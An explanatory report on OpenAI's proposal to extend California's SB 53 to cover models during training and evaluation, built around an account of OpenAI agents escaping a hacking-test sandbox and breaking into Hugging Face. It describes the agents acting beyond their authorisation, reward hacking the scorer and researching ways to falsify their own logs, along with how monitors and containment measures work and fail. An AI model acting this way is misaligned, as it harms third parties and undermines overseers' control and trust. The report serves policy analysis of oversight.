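# OpenAI's proposal for cybersecurity requirements throughout AI model development under California's SB 53

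## What OpenAI asked California to change

On Friday 21 August 2026, OpenAI asked California to tighten the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), its law on the most capable AI models. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the law in September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires large AI companies to publish how they manage the most serious risks from their models and to report certain incidents to the state. OpenAI wants the law to also cover the months when a company is still training and testing a model, before public release.

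OpenAI made the request in a LinkedIn post by its global affairs team. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, which drew on Chase DiFeliciantonio's report for Politico, describes OpenAI as the first major AI laboratory to seek changes to the law. A month earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that two of its models had escaped an internal test and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had not supported SB 53 until after Newsom signed it. Its stated aim in the post was to "raise the safety and security bar across the industry", as quoted in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026).

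### The wording of the post

The post makes two requests, which Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* quotes at length. The first is for "requiring monitoring of frontier models under training or evaluation for potential serious incidents". (A frontier model is, roughly, a general-purpose model trained with an enormous amount of computing power.) The incidents OpenAI had in mind are ones in which a model's behaviour "could bypass a third party's security controls" and expose confidential information belonging to that party. The second request is for "strengthening cybersecurity protections throughout the model-development lifecycle" in order "to prevent frontier models from circumventing internal security controls".

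OpenAI's whole public request on cybersecurity is about one sentence long, and its meaning depends mostly on the purpose OpenAI attached to it. The sentence concerns containment, which means keeping a model from getting past its own developer's controls and reaching systems it has no permission to use. People who worry about security at an AI company are usually thinking of theft protection, which means keeping human intruders from getting into the company's computers and copying or tampering with a model. The two overlap, since a network that lets nothing out hinders both a thief and a model, but a company could be good at one and poor at the other.

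The monitoring in OpenAI's other request alerts staff when a model is doing something it should not, whereas containment has to prevent it. The monitoring request, as OpenAI worded it, is also about harm to third parties. If a model escaped its test but reached only another part of OpenAI's own network, it would have circumvented internal controls without harming any third party, so only the cybersecurity request would cover it.

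OpenAI repeated both requests in its newsletter, *The Prompt*, but called for updates that would do these things "among other provisions", so the list in the post was incomplete. The newsletter's request for stronger cybersecurity throughout the lifecycle also omits the purpose given in the post, so its wording alone would cover protection against theft too. One of the other provisions became public on 9 September, when OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane (2026), wrote in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* that the company had also advocated in California for prompt written notice to organisations whose systems a model breaks into.

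Legislators would have to settle many details to turn the post into law. The published wording includes no draft amendment, security standard or penalty. OpenAI did not define the "model-development lifecycle", a phrase that does not appear in SB 53. It also did not say whether the Legislature should prescribe particular controls or require companies to describe their own and follow them. Quiroz-Gutierrez interprets the post as a call for mandatory requirements. That is the natural reading, but the wording is also consistent with a duty to publish and follow one's own containment plan.

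No OpenAI letter or draft text on amending SB 53 appears to be public, although the company does sometimes publish its letters on California bills. A week after the LinkedIn post, OpenAI (2026) wrote to Newsom in support of SB 1119, a bill on children's safety with companion chatbots, and put the letter online. Lehane's September sentence on notice is much more exact than anything in the post, and includes conditions about authorisation and what the model must have done to the other organisation's systems. This suggests OpenAI gave people in Sacramento something more detailed than it gave the public, but that is a guess based on the sentence's style.

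OpenAI's late-August request for a state security requirement was also a change from what it had wanted from the states five weeks earlier. On 15 July, six days before the company disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, Lehane (2026) set out the core of a good state law in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*: a documented safety framework with published risk assessments, reporting of serious incidents, and independent audits. Lehane warned that going beyond the essentials risked "policy creep", and listed strong security standards among the things Congress should require.

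The Next Web remarked that OpenAI had not said whether it would monitor models in training if the amendments failed, but the company had in effect already started. According to the newsletter, OpenAI had widened monitoring and tightened security in the places where it develops its models, applied both earlier in training than before, and paused for two weeks one kind of training on the latest models intended for release. In September Lehane added stronger isolation for research workloads to the list. OpenAI took these steps voluntarily. In the post, it asks California to require monitoring and stronger cybersecurity from developers, but only in general terms, without mentioning the isolation of research workloads or pauses in training.

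### From pretraining to release

A company building a new general-purpose model starts with a very large set of numbers, more or less random at first, and a huge collection of text, computer code and images. In pretraining, the model repeatedly predicts the next piece of this material, and after each round software adjusts the numbers slightly so that the right answer would have been more likely. This takes weeks or months on thousands of chips. By the end, the numbers, called the model weights, hold most of what the model has learned, and anyone who copies them has a copy of the model.

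A pretrained model can continue a text but is not yet much use for carrying out a job. To make it more useful, the company applies reinforcement learning, which OpenAI's newsletter defines as "a training method that uses feedback to improve how models behave". The company gives the model a task, such as repairing a faulty program. An automatic check scores the attempt, and the software adjusts the model's weights to make whatever earned a good score more likely. The model practises in a test environment, or sandbox, which is a computer that the company isolates as far as it can from everything else. From this stage on, the model runs commands and writes files on working machines, although nobody outside the company has access to it.

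Evaluation means testing what the model can do or tends to do. Companies evaluate half-finished versions as well as the final one, so the stage overlaps with training. They take safeguards off for some tests, because a model that has learned to refuse hacking requests would do badly on a hacking test whatever its real ability. The California Assembly's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026), a background paper for a hearing on 10 August, reports that the two models in the OpenAI test that went wrong ran with their ordinary safety restrictions reduced or switched off. The test environment then has to contain the model with less help than usual from the model's own training.

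If the results satisfy the company, its staff begin to use the model, often to write code or run experiments, which can involve giving it access to the company's real systems. OpenAI recently added a check at this stage. For Astra, a model it was preparing in August, Lehane describes a mandatory evaluation of alignment (whether the model behaves as its developers intend) before wider use inside the company.

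The company then releases the model. SB 53 uses the word "deploy", which covers making a model available to a third party to use, modify, copy or combine with other software. Giving a third party the model mainly so that they can help develop or evaluate it does not count. External testers can therefore have a model for weeks without it counting as deployed under the law. After release, the company may train the model further and put out a new version. When it retires the model, the weights usually remain in storage.

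OpenAI's monitoring request explicitly covers two of these stages, training and evaluation. Its cybersecurity request uses the word "throughout", so it presumably also covers use by the company's own staff. OpenAI has not said whether it covers models already released or retired.

### Whom SB 53 covers and how the state enforces it

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) sets AI developers' duties according to training compute and revenue. A frontier developer is a company that has trained, or begun to train, a frontier model, which is a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, including any later reinforcement learning or fine-tuning. If the company and its affiliates also had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year, it is a large frontier developer and has the most duties, including four main ones. It must publish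 and follow a frontier AI framework, a document on how it manages catastrophic risk. It must publish a transparency report, with summaries of its risk assessments, when it deploys a new model. It must send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries, by default every three months, of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its internal use of its models. It must also report any critical safety incident, one of a short list of serious events, to that office within 15 days of discovering it. Only the Attorney General can sue for the civil penalty, which depends on the severity of the violation and cannot exceed $1 million per violation.

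SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. Only certain kinds of incident count, including a cyberattack conducted without meaningful human oversight.

Frontier developers below the revenue threshold must also publish a transparency report, though a shorter one, and report critical safety incidents, and they may not mislead the public about catastrophic risk. The penalty section covers only large frontier developers, so a start-up that trained a frontier model and hid an incident would break the law without facing this fine. The Assembly's background paper describes the law as applying to developers with more than $500 million in revenue, which is roughly true of the penalties but not of the law as a whole. Brookings,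 a Washington think tank, estimated that five to eight companies fall under the law, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft.

An amendment that used these definitions would have the same gaps. Carnegie Endowment (2025) pointed out that the Chinese company DeepSeek's latest models at the time fell below the computing threshold, although US government testers had found them far easier to hijack than comparable American models. More efficient training could allow other capable models to fall below the threshold too. The state's Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027, and every year after that, whether to update the definitions. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) lists which companies to cover among the choices California faces in implementing the law.

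SB 53's definitions also complicate a rule about models still in training. A company becomes a frontier developer as soon as it starts a training run that it intends to take past the computing threshold, but a frontier model is defined as one that "was trained" with that much computing. The definition clearly covers a model undergoing reinforcement learning after it has passed the threshold. A new model halfway through pretraining may not yet be a frontier model, so lawmakers would need to specify when a duty to monitor or contain "frontier models" in training begins.

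OpenAI's silence on penalties matters for a similar reason. The fine applies only to four failures: not publishing or sending a required document, making a false or misleading statement, not reporting an incident, and not complying with one's own framework. If the Legislature added containment to the topics that every framework must cover, a company that broke its own published containment rules would be liable under the section as it stands. If legislators instead created a separate duty to contain models, they would also have to add it to the list for the fine to apply. Even then, a $1 million fine would be small, at 0.2% of the lowest revenue that makes a company a large frontier developer.

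There is some doubt about how well the existing duties work. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reports that Attorney General Rob Bonta has announced an investigation into the Hugging Face break-in, and that an official of the Office of Emergency Services said the break-in "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. At the August hearing, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy and consumer protection committee, told colleagues, "It's unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53."

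## How OpenAI's models came to break into other companies' systems

OpenAI slowed its research in the summer of 2026 for two reasons, according to its 18 August post *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). One was the Hugging Face intrusion. The other was early evidence that Astra, the model it was preparing for release, might have reached the top level on the company's own scale of hacking ability. Astra took no part in the intrusion, but both developments raised the question of how to protect against a model before its release. OpenAI made its request to California three days after the post.

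### How OpenAI rated its models' hacking ability

The scale comes from OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), its policy on AI abilities that could lead to severe harm. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The policy sets two thresholds for cybersecurity. A model is High if it removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale cyber operations, for example by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets, or by automating the search for useful security flaws and the attacks that exploit them. A model is Critical if, given suitable tools, it can find previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems and turn them into working attacks without human help. A model is also Critical if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target, given only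 a general goal.

Roughly, a High model makes familiar attacks easier and more common, while a Critical one could produce attacks for which defenders have no precedent. For a High model, OpenAI requires security controls during development, safeguards against misuse before outside release, and safeguards against the model's own misbehaviour before large-scale use within the company. For a Critical model, it requires safeguards during development whether or not it plans a release, and it commits to halting development until it has determined what safeguards would be sufficient. So OpenAI had accepted by April 2025 that some models need strong protections long before release, but it kept the strictest rule for a kind of model it did not yet have. However, in the entry for the High level, OpenAI warns that a model that could get past sandboxing or monitoring and work on its own for long periods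 might compromise the company's ability to keep track of every other risk.

OpenAI first treated a release as High on 5 February 2026, with the programming model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) says the company had no definitive evidence that the model met the threshold but could not rule it out. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to pass all three of OpenAI's screening tests, which consist of professional-level hacking puzzles, attacks on real web applications, and long operations against a simulated network. OpenAI considers passing all three necessary for a High rating but not sufficient. Even the simulated network, the most realistic test, lacks the defences and monitoring that might interrupt a real attack.

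The Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without the safeguards against misbehaviour that the company's own policy required for a model rated High. OpenAI replied that the policy's wording was ambiguous and that those safeguards were necessary only for a model that could also work on its own for long periods (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). Its tests suggested that GPT-5.3-Codex could not, though the company admitted it had no definitive way to measure this. Five months later, two other OpenAI models kept up an attack for days with nobody directing them.

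Astra's rating also began as a precaution. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), posted on 7 August, said only that the company could not rule out the Critical level. The formal rating followed on 1 September, in OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). By then Astra had scored 100% on a test of building attacks from known flaws. Because the model might have seen those flaws in training, OpenAI also tested it on 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. Astra did far better on these than GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model with a High rating, and it also found and used two flaws that the software's maintainers had not known about. In expert-led assessments, it found unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and a well-protected operating system and built working attacks on both.

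OpenAI's first Critical model, Astra, came less than seven months after its first High release. Because Astra was the first, neither of the models that broke into Hugging Face in July had a Critical rating, and OpenAI had not applied its strictest rule about development to them.

### The test

An agent is a model that works through a task with tools, and a company can run thousands of agents from one model at once. In July, OpenAI was running agents on ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability from a paper that the software developer Simon Willison dates to 11 May 2026. Each task gives the agent software with a known vulnerability. The agent has to exploit it and bring back a piece of data, called a flag, to prove that it got in.

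OpenAI uses tests such as ExploitGym to decide what safeguards a model needs before release. It ran ExploitGym without the classifiers, or automatic filters, that keep its public models from pursuing dangerous hacking. Some agents could also do far more reasoning than OpenAI's products allow.

None of OpenAI's models had ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Some tasks were probably impossible. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, which tests AI models, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, which studies how to control them, spent six days at OpenAI's offices. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), explains that the test's developers had accidentally included some broken tasks because it is hard to tell whether anyone can actually exploit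 a given vulnerability. Much of the trouble seems to have begun with these broken tasks. The unsolved tasks made up 22% of the test, but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with each other during the incident.

A research model that OpenAI used internally and never meant to release carried out most of the intrusion. OpenAI had trained it to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sold to the public, accounted for roughly 5% of the activity, according to a summary of the investigation by Greenblatt (2026).

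### From the first signs to disclosure

Agents in the test environment had no direct internet connection, but they could install software through a supporting service, hosted by OpenAI, that was connected to the internet. Flaws in that service eventually allowed the agents to get out of the test environment.

The first signs came during training, two months before the intrusion. According to the technical report OpenAI published on 26 August, an agent had to complete a spreadsheet on 8 May using linked files it could not open, though OpenAI had not intended the task to be impossible. The agent tried to break through the supporting service to fetch the files, but failed. Within days, agents that OpenAI meant to keep separate were sharing information. By 26 May some had reached the internet, and an internal team noticed around that time. Also on 26 May, agents in an unrelated research project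 used Hugging Face users' credentials, which were already exposed online, to create a repository on Hugging Face's platform. OpenAI has found no evidence connecting that episode to the July attack.

On 26 June, agents taking ExploitGym gained administrator access to the supporting service. A security tool flagged unusual network activity the next day. Staff traced it to the test and found that the agents were using the service to communicate and to reach other parts of the network. The on-call responders still advised that the run did not need to be stopped.

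Late on 4 July the agents overloaded the service and it went down. The next day, responders discovered that agents had taken control of it. The responders took the service offline, revoked the agents' credentials and brought up a rebuilt version. OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity tests on 7 July. OpenAI says the leaders of the response did not yet understand the significance of the communication between agents, even though an internal team had seen some of it in May and the on-call staff had seen more in June.

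Early on 8 July, agents regained internet access through another flaw in the same service. Two days later, one of them found 14 Hugging Face users' credentials in a public dataset. On 11 July, agents got into Hugging Face's production systems, which run its live service. In under 13 hours, they went from running commands in one small part of those systems to having administrator-level access across several clusters of machines. The intrusion continued until 13 July.

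Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion itself. It announced on 16 July that an AI agent had broken in, but did not know whose. The next day OpenAI asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data. On 19 July an alert at OpenAI pointed to odd activity in its research systems, where agents were gaining full administrator access to a cluster. Investigators then found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored, and on 20 July the two companies concluded that they were probably looking at the same incident. OpenAI told the public on 21 July.

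Eight days after agents entered Hugging Face's systems, an attack on OpenAI's own network led the company to discover the break-in. The Decoder reported that Hugging Face had already contacted the FBI by the time OpenAI recognised the agents as its own models.

The attack on OpenAI's own cluster involved another unreleased model, from the same family as Astra but with different later training. OpenAI treats this attack as separate from the events that led to the Hugging Face breach. Taken alone, it is a breach that only the cybersecurity half of OpenAI's request to California would address.

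In its technical report, OpenAI calls the July intrusion an outlier that resulted from a rare combination of impossible tasks, persistent models and messages between agents. Some of the company's other findings make it look less unusual. The agent with the spreadsheet was doing office work, yet it responded to an obstacle by attacking the infrastructure around it. OpenAI also found that this kind of out-of-bounds probing became more common during a reinforcement learning run that contributed to the internal model, and that agents had sometimes earned rewards for it. The tests then gave the models opportunities to act on this tendency. A rule that applied only to the final tests before release would have missed the first two months of signs, and might not have applied at all to a research model with no planned release.

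### The size of the intrusion and the agents' apparent aim

The agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They also collected credentials for its databases, cloud accounts and internal messaging. They altered one private repository and drafted another change, but nothing they wrote reached a released product. According to The Decoder, Hugging Face counted about 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days in its forensic analysis.

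Wijk and colleagues found that about 1,200 agents sent one another more than 70,000 messages and files, and that around 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. They divided up the work, and some took risks with their own tasks to gather information for the others.

In an update of 28 July, OpenAI (2026) reported that its models had used exposed credentials to enter accounts on four other services. The models used one account to relay and prepare the attack and another to store data, and only read what was in the remaining two. The technical report also describes agents taking over an application that one of Modal's customers was running on its cloud platform, though Modal confirmed that the platform itself was not compromised. OpenAI found no effect on its own customers' data.

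OpenAI first said the models had been "hyperfocused" on solving ExploitGym and had gone to Hugging Face to get the answers, but Wijk and colleagues think the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked. Within hours of making contact, the agents had found a general way to produce the right flag for any task. But after reading the ExploitGym paper, they reasoned that the scorer would also check whether they had obtained the flag by the intended route. OpenAI's version of the test made no such check, so the agents could have passed by submitting their flags without attacking Hugging Face.

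Both accounts describe cheating on a test, but they suggest different remedies. Keeping answer keys off the internet might discourage an agent that is looking for answers, though it would have made little difference to agents that already had them.

The evidence about aims comes mostly from the agents' chain of thought, the text a model writes as it works through a problem, which may not capture everything that drives its behaviour. Wijk and colleagues had about 1,300 full transcripts, each extremely long, and had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. In one transcript, an agent wrote "This is arguably unauthorized" about the attack on Hugging Face, but went on to argue that the goal lay there. Others declined to join in. Whatever OpenAI had taught these models about staying within bounds led some agents to object or refuse, but it did not stop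 hundreds of agents from going ahead.

People in the field already knew about the general problem. Ariel Herbert-Voss, OpenAI's first security hire, told KQED that one topic of the job had been what happens when models can cheat their way through the infrastructure around them, and called it "a really difficult problem to defend against" (*How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*).

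### Safeguards on products and on tests

OpenAI ran these tests without safeguards that it had on its released products, which is the most important finding for its proposal to California. Customers' requests pass through filters that look for dangerous hacking. The products come with standing instructions, called a system prompt, and those in OpenAI's coding product, Codex, encourage the model to stay within bounds. Codex also offers a review mode, in which a second model checks risky actions before the first can carry them out. The July runs had none of these safeguards. OpenAI also had monitors that checked models' chains of thought for signs of misconduct. It was already using them on many training runs and on most of its staff's use of coding agents, but not on these evaluations.

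OpenAI had a good reason to leave the filters off a hacking test, but that reason does not apply to monitoring, which need not affect the agent's performance. In one of its later tests of Astra, OpenAI ran safeguards in an observation-only mode, where they recorded problems without interfering.

After the incident, OpenAI estimated that the monitoring system it had in August would have caught the early activity and alerted the security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face. It also built a test of how often a model tries to compromise infrastructure while taking ExploitGym. The rate could fall by a factor of more than 100 when the model ran with ChatGPT's standing instructions and surrounding software. The technical report gives a similar figure for Codex, from experiments it calls preliminary, in which the review mode would have flagged most of the dangerous actions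 in each run.

These estimates are good evidence that OpenAI already had useful tools and had not extended them to the places where it was testing its models, but weaker evidence of how events would have gone if it had. The monitoring estimate is for the system as it stood in August. By then OpenAI had deliberately made its monitors better at catching the kinds of behaviour in the incident, as part of its review of old training and test runs. A monitor will tend to do well on a case its designers have just studied, and the next incident may look different. OpenAI also gave no false-alarm rate with the estimate, and a system that flagged all activity would have caught this incident too.

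OpenAI received a warning on 27 June, two weeks before the breach, and traced it to the right test, but the run continued. The company has since written that some early signals should have prompted an earlier response. An alert on 9 or 10 July would have helped only if the person who received it had been more prepared to stop the run than the responders in June were.

The hundredfold reduction in the rate is large, but OpenAI was running so many agents that some could still have joined the attack. If the reduction had applied evenly to the 700 or so that did join, about seven would have remained. According to Greenblatt, a single agent designed the method that let hundreds of others draw data from Hugging Face within hours. The reduction could also have had a greater effect, since the agents drew one another in and a handful might never have drawn in many others. Nobody can tell from a test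 of individual agents which would have happened.

By September OpenAI was claiming more strongly that its production safeguards of the time would have prevented the incident altogether. In one sense this is almost certainly right. The technical report notes that the product filters would have flagged the agents' ordinary ExploitGym work as unsafe, so with every safeguard on, little of the hacking test could have run. But the claim does not settle how far a company can protect a test and still get a useful result from it, which is what companies need to know.

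The outside investigators did not check any of these figures. Their agreement with OpenAI excluded the question of how well its safeguards worked, and they did not see the company's technical report before it was published. They found that agents had researched ways to falsify records of their own work, mainly to fool the automatic scorer. OpenAI reports that none of the attempts it saw affected the logs its monitors read. That supports the company's estimate for July, but it is less reassuring about more capable models.

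The way companies train the models may partly explain the break-ins. OpenAI used the hardest ExploitGym tasks to build a simulated test with off-limits targets within reach. GPT-5.6 Sol, without production safeguards, pursued them in 56% of runs, and Astra in none. Astra is the better hacker, so greater ability does not necessarily lead to more of this behaviour. But OpenAI designed the test around an incident it had already investigated, so the result does not prove that Astra would behave well in a situation its developers had not anticipated. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reported that researchers think better security controls alone will not prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. If they are right, a legal duty about cybersecurity would address only part of the problem, though containment would still matter whenever training had failed.

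### Incidents at other companies

On July 20, the day before OpenAI disclosed its role in the Hugging Face breach, it described a separate case in which an unreleased model had left its sandbox and posted to GitHub, a site where programmers share code, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models*. According to Mission Local, Reuters tied the company in September to a previously undisclosed incident in May, in which autonomous agents had hijacked a German website.

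Anthropic had reported in April that an early version of its Mythos model escaped from an isolated system and sent a message after a researcher challenged it to do so. The incident was much less alarming than what happened at Hugging Face, since the researcher had asked for the escape, but the model then went beyond the request and built itself a route to the wider internet.

When KQED covered the Hugging Face disclosure in July, OpenAI and Anthropic were the only frontier developers that had announced containment failures. KQED cautioned that Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and others might have had failures they had not announced. Within about two weeks, Meta disclosed one. A model it was developing had reached the internet and hacked a third party's system after an outside testing company made a setup error, according to *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026),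 a news report on the website of Rep. Lieu's office. Mission Local has since reported several incidents at Anthropic and Meta in which models got into other organisations' live systems without permission.

Other developers have had this problem too, although the Hugging Face attack is the most serious case that any company has made public. It is impossible to say how common such incidents are, because the public knows mostly about those that companies chose to reveal. OpenAI's models got out through previously unknown software flaws, while a mistake by an outside testing company helped Meta's get out. A containment duty that covered only a developer's own computers would have missed the Meta case.

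## What SB 53 already requires on security, and against whom

Only one clause of SB 53 is expressly about cybersecurity, and it deals with keeping people from taking or altering model weights. Another clause, on how a company uses its own models, mentions models that get around oversight. How much OpenAI's request would add depends mainly on whether this second clause already covers a model that leaves its test environment.

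### How theft protection differs from containment

A company can make its models very hard to steal without making them any easier to contain. One way to protect weights is to limit how much data can leave the data centre that holds them. A large model's weights take up so much space that a tight limit could stretch a theft from minutes to weeks, giving staff time to notice. But a model attacking someone else's computer can keep running on its developer's chips and send only its commands over the network. These are short pieces of text, so a limit tight enough to prevent theft could still let the whole attack through.

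Encrypting stored weights also protects only against human thieves, such as somebody who steals a disk. The company has to decrypt the weights to run the model, and after that the encryption doesn't limit what the model does. Background checks on staff, or a rule that two people must approve any access to the weights, have the same weakness.

Some containment measures are equally ineffective against theft. The review mode in Codex checks only what a model does, so it would not catch an employee copying weights to a private drive. Running each agent on a disposable machine with no route to the rest of the network helps contain the agent, but it does little to stop a thief, because the weights are usually on other machines.

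Many measures serve both purposes. A password that expires within minutes and opens only one system limits what either an intruder or an agent can do with it. A model could also copy its own weights to an outside server, which would be both a theft and an escape. Still, a legislature that wanted to "strengthen cybersecurity" could add a great deal of protection for weights without fixing the weaknesses behind the July break-in.

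### The clause on model weights

SB 53 lists ten topics that a large frontier developer's framework must cover, including its thresholds for identifying dangerous abilities and its use of outside assessors. The seventh is how the developer uses cybersecurity to protect "unreleased model weights" against "modification or transfer" that it has not authorised, whether by "internal or external parties", so the framework must address threats from the company's own employees as well as from hackers.

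"Unreleased" most naturally describes the weights, not the product. OpenAI sells access to GPT-5.6 Sol but doesn't release its weights, so the clause should cover that model as well as models still in development. It doesn't cover weights that a developer has published. The word "modification" extends the clause to sabotage, such as planting a hidden behaviour in a model without copying it.

The clause covers only model weights. SB 53 does not require companies to secure their source code or research methods, though a rival could learn a great deal from either. The clause also does not cover customers' data or the computers used to train and test models. SB 53 defines a model weight as a parameter "in a frontier model", so the clause may not yet cover a model halfway through pretraining, even though such a model can already be worth stealing.

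SB 53 is less clear about a model that steals its own weights, because it does not define "party", which in ordinary legal usage means a person or an organisation. A court might treat the model as an internal party, or might hold the company responsible for whatever protection it had promised. Either way, the clause would apply because the weights had moved, so it does not cover a model that breaks into another company without moving its weights.

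SB 53 requires only large frontier developers to have a framework. A start-up that trained a frontier model would therefore have no duty under the law to protect the model's weights, even though a thief could do as much harm with them as with OpenAI's.

### The clause on internal use

The tenth topic comes closest to containment. The framework must describe how the developer goes about "assessing and managing catastrophic risk resulting from the internal use" of its models, including risks from "a frontier model circumventing oversight mechanisms".

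SB 53 does not define "internal use". The term clearly covers employees having a model write code on the company's own systems. Whether it covers a training run or a hacking test is harder to decide. The definition of catastrophic risk refers to a developer's "development, storage, use, or deployment" of a model, which suggests that the Legislature saw development and use as different activities. But the Legislature also directed that the law "shall be liberally construed to effectuate its purposes", and it would be odd to say that OpenAI is not using a model that runs commands on its machines for days.

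A company that found a catastrophic risk in its own training runs would have to describe what it does about that risk, even if a court held that training is not internal use. The framework's third topic, how the developer applies mitigations for catastrophic risk, is not limited to internal use, and the definition of catastrophic risk includes risk arising from development.

The threshold for catastrophic risk, 50 casualties or $1 billion in property damage, is a much bigger restriction. Property includes intangible property, so destroyed data could count, but a fall in a company's share price does not. The listed kinds of incident suit containment well, since they include unsupervised cyberattacks and a model "evading the control of its frontier developer or user". But if a company concludes that an escape from one of its tests could not plausibly do damage on that scale, SB 53 does not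 require it to say how it would prevent the escape.

### The confidential summaries

By default, large frontier developers must send the Office of Emergency Services summaries of internal-use risk every quarter. A developer can choose another reasonable schedule if it tells the office in writing.

SB 53 keeps these summaries confidential by exempting them from California's public records law and limiting access within the office to people with a specific need to know. Earlier versions of the bill would have required public disclosure of risk assessments for internally used models, but lawmakers replaced that requirement with the confidential summaries, according to the California Legislature's analysis of the amendments.

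There is good reason to keep the internal-use summaries confidential, because a detailed account of how a model might get around a company's monitoring would help an attacker. But while the office must review reports of critical safety incidents and, from 2027, publish an annual report on them, SB 53 imposes neither duty for the summaries. The law also expressly allows the state to pass incident reports and certain whistleblowers' reports to the Legislature and the Governor, but that permission does not cover the summaries. Legislators deciding whether to add a containment duty may therefore know little about what companies have already told the state about containment.

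The summaries would also be a poor way to warn of incidents. The break-in at Hugging Face came only about six and a half weeks after the first known time OpenAI's agents reached the internet, so both events could fall between two quarterly summaries. The law also requires OpenAI to summarise its assessments, so the company might have had nothing to send if staff had not recognised the agents' behaviour as a possible catastrophic risk.

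### Rules that each company writes for itself

SB 53 requires a developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework describing how it "approaches" each topic. The law does not define an adequate approach. It sets no required level of protection for weights, lists no controls, and includes no test that a sandbox must pass. A developer must explain how it incorporates national and international standards, but it does not have to adopt any particular one.

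A specific promise therefore creates a specific duty. If a company's framework commits it to having two people approve every access to its weights, the Attorney General can sue when access is granted on one person's approval. A promise of "appropriate safeguards" gives the Attorney General much less basis to sue.

Companies can also revise their frameworks. They must review them at least once a year and, within 30 days of a material change, publish the new version and a justification for the change. SB 53 sets no standard for that justification. Companies can also redact a published framework to protect their cybersecurity or trade secrets. They must then keep the full text for five years and describe what they withheld and why, as far as those same concerns permit. Because redactions are easiest to defend when they concern security, outsiders may learn least about how companies secure their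 model weights.

Lawmakers chose this form deliberately. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, described it in a California State Senate press release as codifying voluntary commitments that Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had already made. The July 2025 version of the bill required annual third-party audits from 2030, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), but the final law does not. Lawmakers also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

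Without audits, the state has to find out in other ways when a company breaks its commitments. SB 53 protects employees responsible for managing the risk of critical safety incidents if they report violations to the Attorney General, and a security engineer working on containment would probably qualify. Outside groups can also compare a company's framework with what it publishes about each model, and one group did so within six weeks of the law taking effect.

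### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

The Midas Project's February 2026 complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex is the best available example of what SB 53 can enforce on containment, because nobody had to prove that the model had caused harm. The dispute was over whether OpenAI's own Preparedness Framework required safeguards against misbehaviour for that model. OpenAI maintained that the framework required them only for a model that could also work alone for long periods.

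OpenAI's wording was central to the dispute. According to Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, which sets out the Midas Project's position, OpenAI wrote in the introduction to the model's safety report that it was "activating associated safeguards". On a later page, OpenAI acknowledged that the measures might not appear to meet the framework's standard. OpenAI told Fortune it was "confident in our compliance with frontier safety laws, including SB 53". Outside commentators Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler rejected its argument that the framework's language was ambiguous, as did Nathan Calvin, general counsel of Encode, an AI safety advocacy group.

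The Midas Project also disputed the facts. As Nolan reported, it pointed out that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already topped global tests of how well models complete tasks autonomously. It argued that if the rule was unclear, OpenAI should have clarified it before the release, not in the accompanying report.

Under SB 53, a company accused of making a misleading statement has a defence if it made the statement in good faith and the statement was reasonable in the circumstances. The law has no matching defence for a company that fails to comply with its own framework. OpenAI's argument about ambiguity would therefore work better against a charge of misleading the public than against a charge of breaking its framework, though a court could still accept OpenAI's interpretation of the framework.

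No court appears to have considered the alleged violation involving GPT-5.3-Codex. The Attorney General's office told Fortune in February that it could not confirm or deny any investigation, and no penalty or public finding seems to have followed. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, called the alleged violation embarrassing because SB 53 requires so little of companies beyond following a plan they choose themselves and being honest about it.

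After the Hugging Face break-in, Johnston argued that a model that hacked another company for days clearly had long-range autonomy, and he asked where the safeguards were (quoted in Nolan, 2026, *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has...*). This argument is stronger than his February one because OpenAI's original defence depended on the model lacking such autonomy, which would be much harder to claim for the models that ran in July.

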